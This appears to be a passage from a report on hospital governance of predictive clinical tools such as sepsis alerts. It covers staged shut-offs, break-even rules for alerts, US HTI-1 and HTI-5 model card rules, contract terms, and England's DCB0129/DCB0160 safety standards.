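| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before. But the experienced group's confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them.

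The two studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the first days after a shut-off are the riskiest, because staff have only just stopped relying on the tool. Neither study involved sepsis, and a nurse's unaided work on sepsis is quite different from watching a video.

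In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Turning off sepsis alerts for practice would be hard to justify. Instead, on one shift each month, nurses could fill in the paper screening form before looking at the scores. This would keep them in practice and show the hospital how many cases its fallback procedure catches.

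### Shutting off in stages

A hospital can often stop the harm without shutting off the whole tool. The steps and times below are proposals. The "duty lead" is whoever has the authority to shut the tool off at the time, such as the senior nurse or doctor in charge of the hospital overnight.

| Step | When it fits | Who, and how fast | What breaks downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the orders the tool triggers | The alerts are reasonable but the treatment attached to them is harming patients | Duty lead, through IT on call, in 15 minutes | Nurses may lose their standing permission to order tests, so a doctor has to place each order |
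| Raise the alert threshold | Too many false alerts, but the scores still rank patients sensibly | Tool owner, within a day, to a value tested beforehand | The tool misses more cases, and the usual limits for the alert rate no longer apply |
| Limit the tool to some units | The fault affects one ward, laboratory or patient group | Tool owner and IT, within an hour | Patients gain or lose alerts when they change wards |
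| Switch to silent mode | The output is wrong or nobody can explain it | Duty lead, through IT on call, in 15 minutes | Pagers, worklists and timers that depend on the alerts stop too |
| Return to the previous version | The fault began with an update | Tool owner with IT or the developer, in hours or days | The old threshold has to come back as well |
| Stop the model | The program is slowing the record, or other software is using its bad scores | Duty lead, through IT on call, in 15 minutes | Nobody has new scores for troubleshooting, and the last score may stay on screen as if it were current |

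Staff don't have to take these steps in order. If sepsis alerts automatically start a fluid protocol and the alerts are wrong, the duty lead should stop the fluid orders first, because a litre of fluid can do more harm than an unnecessary alert.

Returning to an earlier version of a tool is risky if the hospital doesn't also change the alert threshold. Michigan used a threshold of 6 for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, while version 2 needed a threshold of 14 to 37 to reach 60 percent sensitivity. A hospital that went back to version 1 but kept its version 2 threshold would probably lose most of its alerts and might think the problem was solved.

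The duty lead should be able to shut a tool off by giving a written reason, without having to prove that it is faulty, since proof may take weeks. Each shut-off should also have an expiry time, say 24 hours, by which the tool owner has to extend it or begin the restart checks. Otherwise a pause like Michigan's in 2020 can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Some tools run on the developer's servers, where hospital IT can't stop the model. For these, IT needs a way to block the output from reaching the record, and the hospital should test that block before signing the contract.

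The hospital can't rely on the times in the table until someone has measured them. It should run a drill twice a year, preferably at night, in which the duty lead gives the order to shut the tool off, IT carries it out in a test system, and someone records how long it took and which wards heard about it.

### What patients may lose when alerts stop

If a tool prevents deaths, more patients will die when it is shut off. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the benefit of CHARTwatch, the Toronto deterioration tool. They compared general medicine patients from November 2020 to June 2022, when staff received alerts, with those from November 2016 to June 2020. They made the same comparison in cardiology, kidney and lung units, which never had the alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports 13,649 admissions in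 general medicine and 8,470 in the comparison units. The study excluded palliative patients and those with COVID-19 or influenza.

| Units | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Comparison units, no alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) bases its headline claim of a 26 percent reduction on the relative risk of 0.74. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises medical evidence, is more cautious, noting that the absolute difference is half a percentage point, or one death in 200 admissions, and that the result would no longer be statistically significant if seven patients had had a different outcome. Four of the study's authors co-invented CHARTwatch and may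 acquire shares in the company that bought it. The podcast's guest reviewer directs the commercialisation of AI at the hospital's parent organisation.

Deaths also fell in the units without alerts, which weakens the case further. Dividing 0.74 by 0.89 gives a ratio of 0.83, or a reduction of roughly 17% beyond what happened elsewhere in the hospital. If the two results are independent, the interval around that ratio is about 0.5 to 1.3, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or none.

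There is better evidence for a different tool, which analyses nurses' real-time documentation. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent in the units with the tool and 0.95 percent in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 admissions. Other early warning tools may not have the same benefit, but shutting one off could harm patients.

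If the Toronto difference were entirely due to the tool, ten days without alerts would lead to an expected half an additional death on a general medicine service with 300 admissions a month. That risk is reasonable to accept when stopping dangerous output, but very hard to justify when a repaired tool stays off only because the committee doesn't meet until next month.

In the Toronto programme, an alert started a set response for high-risk patients, and nurses used the risk information to plan monitoring and assign patients. The study can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the response, so during a shut-off the hospital should keep the response and let nurses and doctors start it on their own judgement.

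### The break-even rule

When a tool's accuracy has declined but nothing is obviously broken, a simple calculation can help the tool owner decide whether the alerts are still worth having. Let b be the benefit of a true alert and c the cost of a false one, in the same units, and let p be the positive predictive value. In 100 alerts, 100p are true and 100(1 − p) are false. The alerts do more good than harm when

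p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c, so the hospital should keep the alerts on while

p > c / (b + c)

If the hospital judges that a true alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, then c = 1 and b = 20, and the limit is 1/21, or 4.8 percent.

| Positive predictive value | Benefit per 100 alerts | Cost per 100 alerts | Net | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
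| 12% | 12 × 20 = 240 | 88 | +152 | Keep on |
| 3% | 3 × 20 = 60 | 97 | −37 | Turn off |

In the second case, turning the alerts off may still be premature, because the highest-scoring alerts can be useful even when the full set is not. Suppose 30 of 1,000 alerts are true, and 24 of those 30 are among the 400 alerts with the highest scores. The net value of all 1,000 is 30 × 20 − 970 = −370, but the top 400 have a positive predictive value of 6 percent and a net value of 24 × 20 − 376 = +104. The hospital should then raise the threshold to keep only those 400.

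The harm from a false alert also depends on what the alert triggers automatically. If automatic fluids make a false alert four times as harmful, b is only 5 times c and the limit rises to 16.7 percent, so a tool at 12 percent fails. Removing the automatic orders returns the limit to 4.8 percent, as long as true alerts do about as much good without them.

The hardest part is choosing b, which is easy to set too high. At Michigan's 12 percent, version 1 of the Epic model passes easily if every true alert is worth 20 false ones. But if only the 183 alerts for patients who had not received timely antibiotics were useful, they would offset only 183 × 20 = 3,660 of the 6,128 false alerts, and the tool fails. It would pass only if each useful alert was worth more than 33 false ones. Nobody has measured that ratio, so clinicians and patients should agree on a plausible range before a fault occurs,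 and the tool owner should check whether the decision is the same at both ends of it.

Counting by alert instead of by hospital stay can also reverse the answer. Version 2 passes easily at 13 to 26 percent, the figure by stay, but may fail at 3 to 5 percent, the figure by alert. If a nurse has to assess the patient after every alert, c is the cost of one assessment, and the 3 to 5 percent figure applies. In that case, the calculation should not count the full benefit for every true alert about the same patient.

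The rule doesn't count missed cases. If 40 patients a month have sepsis and a tool flags only two of them, with no false alarms, its positive predictive value is 100 percent even though it misses 38. Its alerts are worth having, but staff who rely on it to find sepsis could miss most cases.

The rule also doesn't account for which patients are harmed. Suppose 800 alerts about older patients include 112 true ones (14 percent) and 200 alerts about younger patients include 8 (4 percent). Overall, 12 percent of alerts are true, so the tool passes, but it does more harm than good for younger patients. The tool owner should repeat the calculation for each large group. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* describes an evaluation of CHARTwatch by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood, and those four categories would be a good starting list.

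Finally, the measured value of p is uncertain. If reviewers read 100 alerts and find 5 true ones, the real figure could be from about 2 to 11 percent, which could put it above or below the limit. The rule is therefore useful for a slow decline that the hospital can study over months, but not when every patient's risk suddenly jumps to 100 percent overnight and nobody knows the positive predictive value. In that case, the duty lead should switch the tool to silent mode and leave the calculation for later.

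### Telling staff and covering the gap

In an outage like CrowdStrike's, staff can see that their computers have crashed. But when IT silences a single tool, the screen looks the same as when the tool is working and has no alerts to show, so nurses who don't know it has been silenced may be reassured by the lack of alerts.

The figures from Oregon Health & Science University show how misleading that is. While the tool is running, 850 of 1,000 patients have no alert, and 26 of those 850 (3.1 percent) have sepsis. Once it is off, all 1,000 have no alert, and 6.4 percent of them have sepsis. A nurse who hasn't heard about the shut-off would underestimate the risk by about half.

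The duty lead should therefore tell the wards as soon as the tool is off, without waiting for an explanation of the fault. The most reliable way is to phone each charge nurse, then post a notice where the score normally appears and mention the shut-off at every handover until the tool is back. The message can be short: "Sepsis alerts are off on all wards since 02:10. Screen every patient with the paper form at 04:00 and 08:00. Next update at 08:00."

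The fallback procedure has to fit the staff on duty. CHARTwatch covered about 84 patients. If a manual check takes three minutes per patient and nurses repeat it every four hours, it adds about 25 hours of work a day, or one extra nurse around the clock. A hospital that can't supply that nurse should decide beforehand which patients to check first, for example new arrivals and anyone whose vital signs have changed. It also needs two forms, one for when the electronic record still works and one for when it doesn't. The second should require only a thermometer, a blood pressure cuff and a pen.

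### Conditions for restarting

One person should be able to shut a tool off, but restarting it should require two people, the tool owner and a senior clinician from the wards that use it. They should sign off on the restart only when the following conditions are met.

1. Staff have found the cause and repaired it, or have gone back to a version without the fault. If nobody has found the cause, a return to normal scores is not enough, because the fault may be intermittent.

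2. The saved faulty case and the reference set now give the right scores in the live system.

3. The data are up to date. After an outage, staff type in hours of paper notes, and the tool could treat yesterday's blood pressure as new.

4. The tool has run in silent mode without new problems. First launches need long silent periods. Toronto's was supposed to last four months, and the pandemic extended it by six. Pou-Prom and colleagues used the time to uncover faulty database connections for medications and nurses' notes, and they removed both inputs with no loss of performance. A restart after a known repair can be much quicker, perhaps a day or two for a unit error, because the question is only whether the inputs and scores are right again.

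5. Someone is reading the silent scores and can act on them. Duke's sepsis tool had a three-month silent period, during which clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* notes that they had instructions to contact the patient's team if they saw someone who needed immediate help.

6. The wards know when the alerts will return and what has changed. Nurses who have just seen the tool fail may otherwise ignore it.

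Bringing alerts back a few wards at a time is safer than turning them all on together. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes this for first launches, going from silent running to single beds or units, with stop rules set beforehand. In a restart, it also limits how many alerts arrive at once. If 40 patients are above the threshold when IT turns the alerts on everywhere, staff may get all 40 alerts at the same time. Duke agreed that one rapid response nurse should handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour, and at that rate 40 alerts would take one nurse ten hours.

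## The US model card rule, 2024 to 2026: what developers tell hospitals about risk

Many of the procedures above depend on facts that only the developer has, such as which patients a tool is unsuitable for, which data it uses, how accurate it was in testing and when it will change. Since the start of 2025, US rules have required developers of certified record systems to supply some of these facts about their predictive tools in a document often called a model card. A new rule ends that requirement on 28 December 2026.

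ONC, the federal office also known as ASTP/ONC, created the requirement in its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). It applied to developers who wanted federal certification for their record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need a certified system to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments (National Law Review). In 2024, 99 percent of hospitals reported having one (Legal 500, *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

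### What HTI-1 required

HTI-1 covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the full definition. It includes the Epic Sepsis Model but not the Brigham's amiodarone alert, because a person wrote the alert's conditions. HTI-1 had a shorter list of disclosures for such alerts.

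For a predictive tool, the regulation listed 31 source attributes in nine groups:

| Group | Number | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | The developer, the source of funding, the value the tool produces and the type of output |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users, and the tool's role in the decision |
| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations or patients for which the tool is unsuitable; known risks and limitations |
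| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data, how relevant and representative those data are, and whether the model uses certain personal variables |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where, how and by whom the tool was tested on outside data, and who the patients were |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own test data and in outside data; studies of the effect on outcomes |
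| Maintenance | 4 | How, and how often, someone monitors validity and fairness; results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

Developers had to supply this information by 31 December 2024, in plain language that users could read on the screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that ONC wanted organisations to use the information to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

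For 11 of the 31 attributes on the list, the record system could show that the information was not available. These included everything about external validation and the update schedule, so a developer could comply without having tested its tool outside the data it was built on.

The other gap was that HTI-1 didn't require developers to list all of a model's inputs. They had to disclose whether it used demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments. But they could leave out details that IT staff need when a score looks wrong, for example that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders or that a deterioration model required creatinine in milligrams per decilitre.

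HTI-1 also required intervention risk management. Developers had to analyse the risks of each predictive tool under eight headings (validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy), reduce the risks they found, and set policies for governing the tool, including how data was acquired and used. They also had to publish a summary of these practices and review it every year. Only the summary was public, so a hospital could learn that a developer had a process for finding risks but not which risks it had found. A hazard log, which is a running list of the ways a system could harm patients, would have been more useful to the hospital.

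### Tools the rule missed

The disclosure duties applied only to predictive tools that the record developer supplied as part of its certified system. Crowell & Moring notes that the duties didn't cover tools the hospital built or bought elsewhere, even if those tools used data from the certified system or showed their output there.

That left out a large share of the tools in use, since most hospitals with predictive AI have models from third parties or their own staff. The certified record system had to provide fields where a hospital could enter source attributes for such tools, but nobody had to fill them in.

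A hospital might use a sepsis score from its record vendor, a deterioration score from a small company and a readmission score from its own data scientists, all shown side by side in the patient's chart. HTI-1 guaranteed a model card only for the sepsis score, and a nurse would have had no reason to notice the difference.

Even for that score, the card might describe a different model from the one the hospital runs, because hospitals can tune version 2 of the Epic model on their own patients. A hospital can't judge the accuracy of its tuned version from the developer's results for the general model, and "validity in local data" was one of the attributes developers could mark unavailable.

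### How far hospitals could rely on the documents

Developers wrote such documents before any rule required them. In 2022 Stanford researchers checked Epic's briefs on its prediction models against published reporting guidelines and found that the briefs left out much of the recommended information. The study predates HTI-1, so it can't show whether the rule made the documents more complete.

Even a complete model card could have misled a hospital about a tool's accuracy. Epic's accuracy figure for version 1 of its sepsis model was much higher than Michigan's, largely because the two defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. HTI-1 required a measure of validity but did not specify which measure to use or how to define the condition. A card with Epic's figure would have met the requirement, yet led a hospital to expect a much better tool than it got.

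A hospital should ask four questions about any accuracy figure. How did the developer decide which patients had the condition? Did it include scores calculated after treatment had started? Which alert threshold did it use? How common was the condition among the patients in the test? If the developer can't answer all four, the figure shouldn't go into the policy.

### Why ONC reversed the rule

In December 2025, less than a year after the disclosures became mandatory, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

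The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 (vol. 91, with the statement of purpose on p. 67917). Objections had persuaded ONC to keep many of the criteria it had planned to drop, and it removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. It still dropped the AI disclosure requirements. According to National Law Review, the rule removes the source attributes from the decision support criterion, along with users' access to them and ability to edit them, intervention risk management, and the duty to keep all this up to date. These changes take effect on 28 December, and several others in the rule take effect on 1 January 2027.

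ONC argues in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" will give developers more time for their customers' needs. It also expects lower barriers to certification to increase competition and so give hospitals more choice. According to National Law Review, ONC's reasoning on the disclosures was that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with them.

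That report is plausible, since a nurse with a minute to respond to an alert won't open a page about training data. But it came from the companies that had to pay for the disclosures, and it concerns clinical users. The tool owner, the governance committee and the IT staff who investigate faults have the most use for a model card. A handful of them might open it a few times a year, which would barely show up in a count of clinical users. ONC would have a stronger argument if it had evidence that those people didn't use the cards either, or that the cards didn't affect their decisions.

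ONC also reasons that widely adopted functions will survive without a mandate, since removing a criterion doesn't oblige developers to remove the function from their products. This works for a field such as family health history, which stays useful once built, but a model card has to be updated when the model changes. If a developer moves hospitals from version 1 of a sepsis tool to version 2 and leaves the old card in place, staff may look up an alert threshold that is far too low for the new version. The American College of Physicians (2026) objected more broadly that wide uptake is no reason to remove criteria that serve as guardrails.

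Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that the change would leave them to vet AI themselves. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget. The National Rural Health Association pointed out that rural hospitals had already invested significantly to comply with HTI-1.

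ONC's estimate of the savings doesn't settle this dispute, because it covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost. The headline figure of $1.55 billion is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, starting in 2027, at a discount rate of 7 percent, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The savings go to developers. ONC assumes that they will invest the money instead of lowering their prices, Legal 500 notes, so hospitals should not expect a discount to pay for their extra work.

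That extra work involves a lot of repetition. Under HTI-1, Epic could write one description of its sepsis model for all the organisations that used it. Without a common document, each organisation may have to ask for the same facts, and those with the fewest staff are the least likely to do so. Commenters also warned that developers might bring back the removed functions as paid extras. ONC replied that the costs "are likely included in the costs that customers currently pay" and that separate prices would at least make them visible.

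The hospitals have the stronger case on who should do the work, because developers already have the information. But ONC's case is stronger on the form of the disclosures, because nobody has shown that the 31 attributes prevented harm, and they left out some of the facts hospitals need most. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of 2026, but hospitals can't plan on that.

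### From a disclosure to a policy clause

The tool owner should save a dated copy of every model card and risk management summary before 28 December, with the tool's version number. The screens may stay after that date, but no certification rule will require anyone to keep them accurate. The hospital can then ask the developer to confirm or correct the saved copy.

A model card is useful only if it changes what staff do. The table below lists a proposed hospital policy clause for each disclosure, with a default for when the developer gives no answer.

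| Disclosure | Where it goes in the policy | What the clause can require | Default if the developer gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope uses | Override rules | The alert screen lists excluded patients, and staff disregard the score for them | Exclude every group too small to assess in local testing |
| Definition of the output | Meaning of an alert | Staff learn whether a 40 is a rank or a 40 percent risk | Hide the number and show only "assess this patient" |
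| Intended users and role | Automatic orders | A tool meant only to inform may not start treatment | No automatic orders |
| Input features, with codes, units and oldest acceptable data | Troubleshooting | IT checks each input; the laboratory warns the tool owner before changing one | Treat any change to the record, laboratory or pharmacy as a possible cause |
| Validation results | Limits for distrust | The owner adjusts the results to local patients and sets limits | Run in silent mode until local results are available |
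| Results by patient group | Subgroup checks | The owner watches groups with weak results more closely | Check all large groups at the hospital's own threshold |
| Known risks and limitations | Hazard log and fallback procedure | Each risk gets a control and an owner | Clinicians and IT draw up their own list before launch |
| Update schedule | Retesting | The owner reruns the reference set before each update | Retest every three months and after every upgrade of the record system |

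Epic, for example, advises that first-hour scores from version 2 of its sepsis model are usable only with a blood count. A hospital can put this advice into its policy as an instruction: "In the first hour, if there is no blood count, do not use the sepsis score. Screen the patient with the paper form." The advice is no help if it is just filed with the purchase documents. It also matters for troubleshooting, because a missing score in that hour may not be a fault. The committee should also ask how many of the hospital's patients develop sepsis before the model can give a usable score.

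### Adjusting a developer's results to local patients

The validation results need the most work before they can go into a policy, because positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a developer reports that its tool flags 60 percent of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 12 percent of those without it. Let s be the first figure, f the second and r the share of the hospital's patients who develop sepsis. The positive predictive value is then

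s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

The numerator is the share of all patients who have both sepsis and an alert, and the denominator is the share who have an alert.

| Sepsis cases per 1,000 stays | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 116 | 13% |
| 64 | 38 | 112 | 25% |
| 120 | 72 | 106 | 41% |

If the developer tested the tool at a hospital like the one in the middle row, its document will list a positive predictive value of 25 percent. A hospital might reasonably decide to review the tool whenever the figure falls below 20 percent. At the hospital in the first row, that rule would trigger a review even though the tool works as described. At the hospital in the last row, the figure could drop from 41 to 21 percent, a serious decline, without triggering a review.

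The hospital in the first row should expect 13.4 percent. If it reviews 400 flagged stays each month, the standard deviation is the square root of 0.134 × 0.866 / 400, or 1.7 percentage points. Limits set three standard deviations either side of the expected rate run from about 8 to 18.5 percent.

These limits are provisional because the formula assumes that s and f are the same across hospitals, but f can differ a lot, as it did between Emory and Oregon. The tool owner can compare the calculation with the first local results, which should then replace it.

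### What the law still requires

After HTI-5, National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining duties under customer contracts, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements and non-discrimination law.

The FDA's requirements apply if the tool is a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The last condition is hard to meet for a model built from many decision trees, particularly when its alert requires action within minutes.

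In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions, in part by relaxing its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A hospital should ask the developer to state in writing whether the tool is a device and, if not, how it meets each condition under the 2026 guidance, rather than try to classify the tool itself. The answer also helps the hospital judge whether the developer can explain what its tool does.

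If the tool is a device, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. When a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must also report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer. The patient safety office should therefore check during every look-back review whether the tool is a device, because the deadline can pass long before anyone has found the cause.

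A 2024 non-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HTI-1 made developers of electronic health records disclose several of the same inputs. HTI-5 removes that requirement, but hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to identify the inputs. A hospital should ask each developer about them in writing and keep the reply, which is evidence of the hospital's effort even if the reply is unhelpful.

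State law adds further duties, which a lawyer has to check for each state. Since January 2026, for example, Texas has required health care providers to tell patients when their care involves AI. Hospitals don't learn from such a law how a tool was tested or when it fails.

The certification programme keeps one useful requirement, that record systems let users give feedback on rule-based alerts. The requirement never covered predictive tools, so a hospital that wants a feedback button next to its sepsis score has to ask for one.

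### Contract terms to replace the lost disclosures

The contract is now a hospital's main way to get this information. Legal 500 advises hospitals to review their licence and service agreements because many of the removed functions will depend on those agreements. The terms and times below are proposals for a hospital's lawyer to adapt.

| Term | What the developer agrees to | Why the hospital needs it |
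|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Supply the 31 source attributes and a full list of inputs with codes and units, and update them with every version | IT can't check a feed it doesn't know about |
| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of a new model, threshold or input, including changes to another company's model inside the product | The hospital needs time to rerun its reference set |
| Known faults | Report any fault that could affect patients within one working day, including faults found at other hospitals | Most hospitals will not have met the fault yet |
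| Incident response | Provide a contact at any hour, a reply within one hour when patients may be at risk, and daily updates until the repair | The tool stays off, or wrong, while the hospital waits |
| Access to logs | Keep inputs, scores, alerts and version numbers for an agreed number of years, and let the hospital export them | Troubleshooting and look-back reviews depend on them |
| Right to disable | Let the hospital stop the tool or any part of it at any time, without permission or penalty | The duty lead can't wait for a developer's approval at night |
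| Previous version | Keep the last version available for an agreed period, with its threshold | Staff can test whether an update caused the fault |
| Testing and publication | Let the hospital test the tool and share the results | Other hospitals learn about weaknesses sooner |

Notice of faults found at other hospitals may be the most useful item on this list. Suppose 50 hospitals run a tool with a hidden fault, and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing it in any given week. A hospital on its own would take ten weeks on average to notice the fault. If the hospitals notice faults independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 notices it in the first week is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent. If the developer then alerted the others promptly, all 50 could know within days. Hospitals may share blind spots, which would lengthen the wait, but a hospital relying only on its own checks would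 almost never learn of the fault sooner.

Above all, hospitals should insist on a contractual right to disable the tool. A slow response from the developer is tolerable if the hospital can shut the tool off and use its fallback procedure in the meantime. Without that right, staff would have to keep working with output they know is wrong until the developer acts. The contract should also state that disabling one tool doesn't switch off other parts of the record system or breach a minimum-use commitment.

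Large health systems can negotiate such terms more easily than small hospitals. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern about small, independent and rural practices, many of which have no IT staff and depend on vendor support. Several small hospitals could present the same list of terms together, or buy through a group that negotiates for them. If a developer still refuses, the hospital can limit what it uses the tool for. For example, it could accept a readmission score without access to logs, because a wrong score rarely puts a patient in immediate danger, but it should not let a sepsis tool start treatment without them.

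A hospital whose own data scientists build a tool has no contract to negotiate, and HTI-1 never required a model card for one. The governance committee can make the same terms a condition of approval and have the head of the data science team sign them. Documentation matters at least as much as for a purchased tool, because the only person who knows which inputs the model uses may leave.

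## England's safety standards and the EU AI Act: how a developer's risk file reaches the hospital

From 28 December 2026, American hospitals will have to negotiate with developers for information about a tool's risks. An English hospital can already ask for the developer's hazard log, and it also has to write its own. Two national standards, first introduced in 2009, cover this work. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys it. (DCB stands for Data Coordination Board, which published them.) Both include decision support, so they cover a sepsis tool whether or not it is labelled AI.

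### The safety officer, the hazard log and the safety case

The developer and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety who carries out the risk assessment. The officer keeps the hazard log, which lists each way the system could harm a patient, along with its rating, controls and owner. The log supports the safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to use.

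A developer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, while each hospital has to write its own under DCB0160, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). Two hospitals may run the same software with different laboratory systems and night staffing.

NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* says that any health organisation looking to implement a product can request the developer's safety documents and should receive them. NHS England's requirements for suppliers, *Clinical Safety*, say that these documents must be good enough for the organisation to make an informed risk assessment. Hospitals should not adopt a product that does not meet the standards, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*.

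### One hazard in two logs

In an invented example, the hazard is "no sepsis alert because the laboratory feed has stopped". Two scales, also invented, rate its severity from 1 (minor harm) to 5 (several deaths) and its likelihood from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 5 (monthly or more). The risk is the severity score multiplied by the likelihood score.

| | Developer's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
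| Cause | The tool receives no new results and keeps using old ones | The link from the laboratory to the record fails about four times a year |
| Harm | A patient with sepsis gets treatment late | The same, mostly at night, when fewer staff see each patient |
| Severity | 4 | 4 |
| Likelihood without a control | 4 | 4 |
| Control | The tool messages IT when no result has arrived for an hour | The message rings the on-call phone, and wards start screening on paper |
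| Likelihood with the control | 1 | 2 |
| Remaining risk | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Owner | The developer's safety officer | The tool owner |

Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm to a patient, so it depends on how long a fault lasts as well as how often it happens. Suppose the hospital has 40 sepsis cases a month and the tool flags 24 of them. If about a fifth of those patients have not yet had timely antibiotics, as at Michigan, an alert could speed up treatment for about five patients a month. Four failures a year that each go unnoticed for four days would put nearly three such patients a year at risk, which gives a likelihood rating of 4. If staff knew about every failure within an hour, about one patient would be put at risk every 35 years, and the rating would be 1.

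The developer's rating of 1 therefore holds only if someone always acts on the message. In this hospital's drills, one message in ten goes unanswered. If those failures still last four days, about one patient every three years is at risk, and the rating becomes 2. The developer couldn't have known this, because the weak point is the hospital's on-call phone. If the hospital's limit for remaining risk is 6, the tool owner needs another control, such as a warning in place of the score on every ward's screen, and would ask the developer to add it.

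NHS Digital applied the same division to software that connects decision support to other systems. *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* leaves the manufacturer to manage the risks of building a connection and the deploying organisation to manage the risks of using it.

The official template can blur the boundary. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) reports that people interpret two of the template's column headings, "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", in very different ways. Safehand sells training on the standards, so it tends to meet people who are confused by them. A hospital that treats the developer's message as an existing control could enter an initial risk of 4 and see nothing to fix, while a hospital that ignores all controls would enter 16 for the same tool. It is safer to record both figures, and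 to lower the rating only for controls that the hospital has tested itself.

### How often the file arrives

In early 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital health technologies they used and how many had safety cases. They received usable data from 178, covering 14,747 deployments. The deployments include record systems and many other products, so the figures aren't specific to predictive AI.

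Of the deployments with the relevant data, 17.3 percent had both the developer's safety case and the hospital's own, and 70.1 percent had neither. About three quarters had no record of the developer's safety case, so for most deployments the hospital had nothing from the developer to copy into its own log. One organisation said that suppliers "should provide this by default" but that it neither requested nor recorded the document.

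The average organisation had both safety cases for 34.7 percent of its systems. That is twice the share across all deployments combined, because organisations with more systems tended to have both for a smaller share of them. The largest organisation to report having both for every system had 50 systems.

These numbers are rough. Some trusts reported three systems and one reported 1,115, which suggests they were counting different things. One trust counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A missing document doesn't prove a product is dangerous, and the study did not assess the quality of the safety cases it counted. Two of the researchers work in firms that sell clinical safety services, so they would gain from stricter enforcement. But the hospitals themselves supplied the data, and the chair of a national council of clinical safety officers called the results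 "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

That council had earlier defended hospitals that gave old systems a low priority, arguing that software that had run for years without trouble was probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that some faults go unnoticed for years. One of their examples is QRISK2, a predictive tool used in general practice.

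### QRISK2: an error that nobody owned

QRISK2 estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. ClinRisk developed it, and the software company TPP built it into SystmOne, a record system for general practices. In April 2016 TPP found that SystmOne was giving some patients the wrong score. The affected scores went back to 2009.

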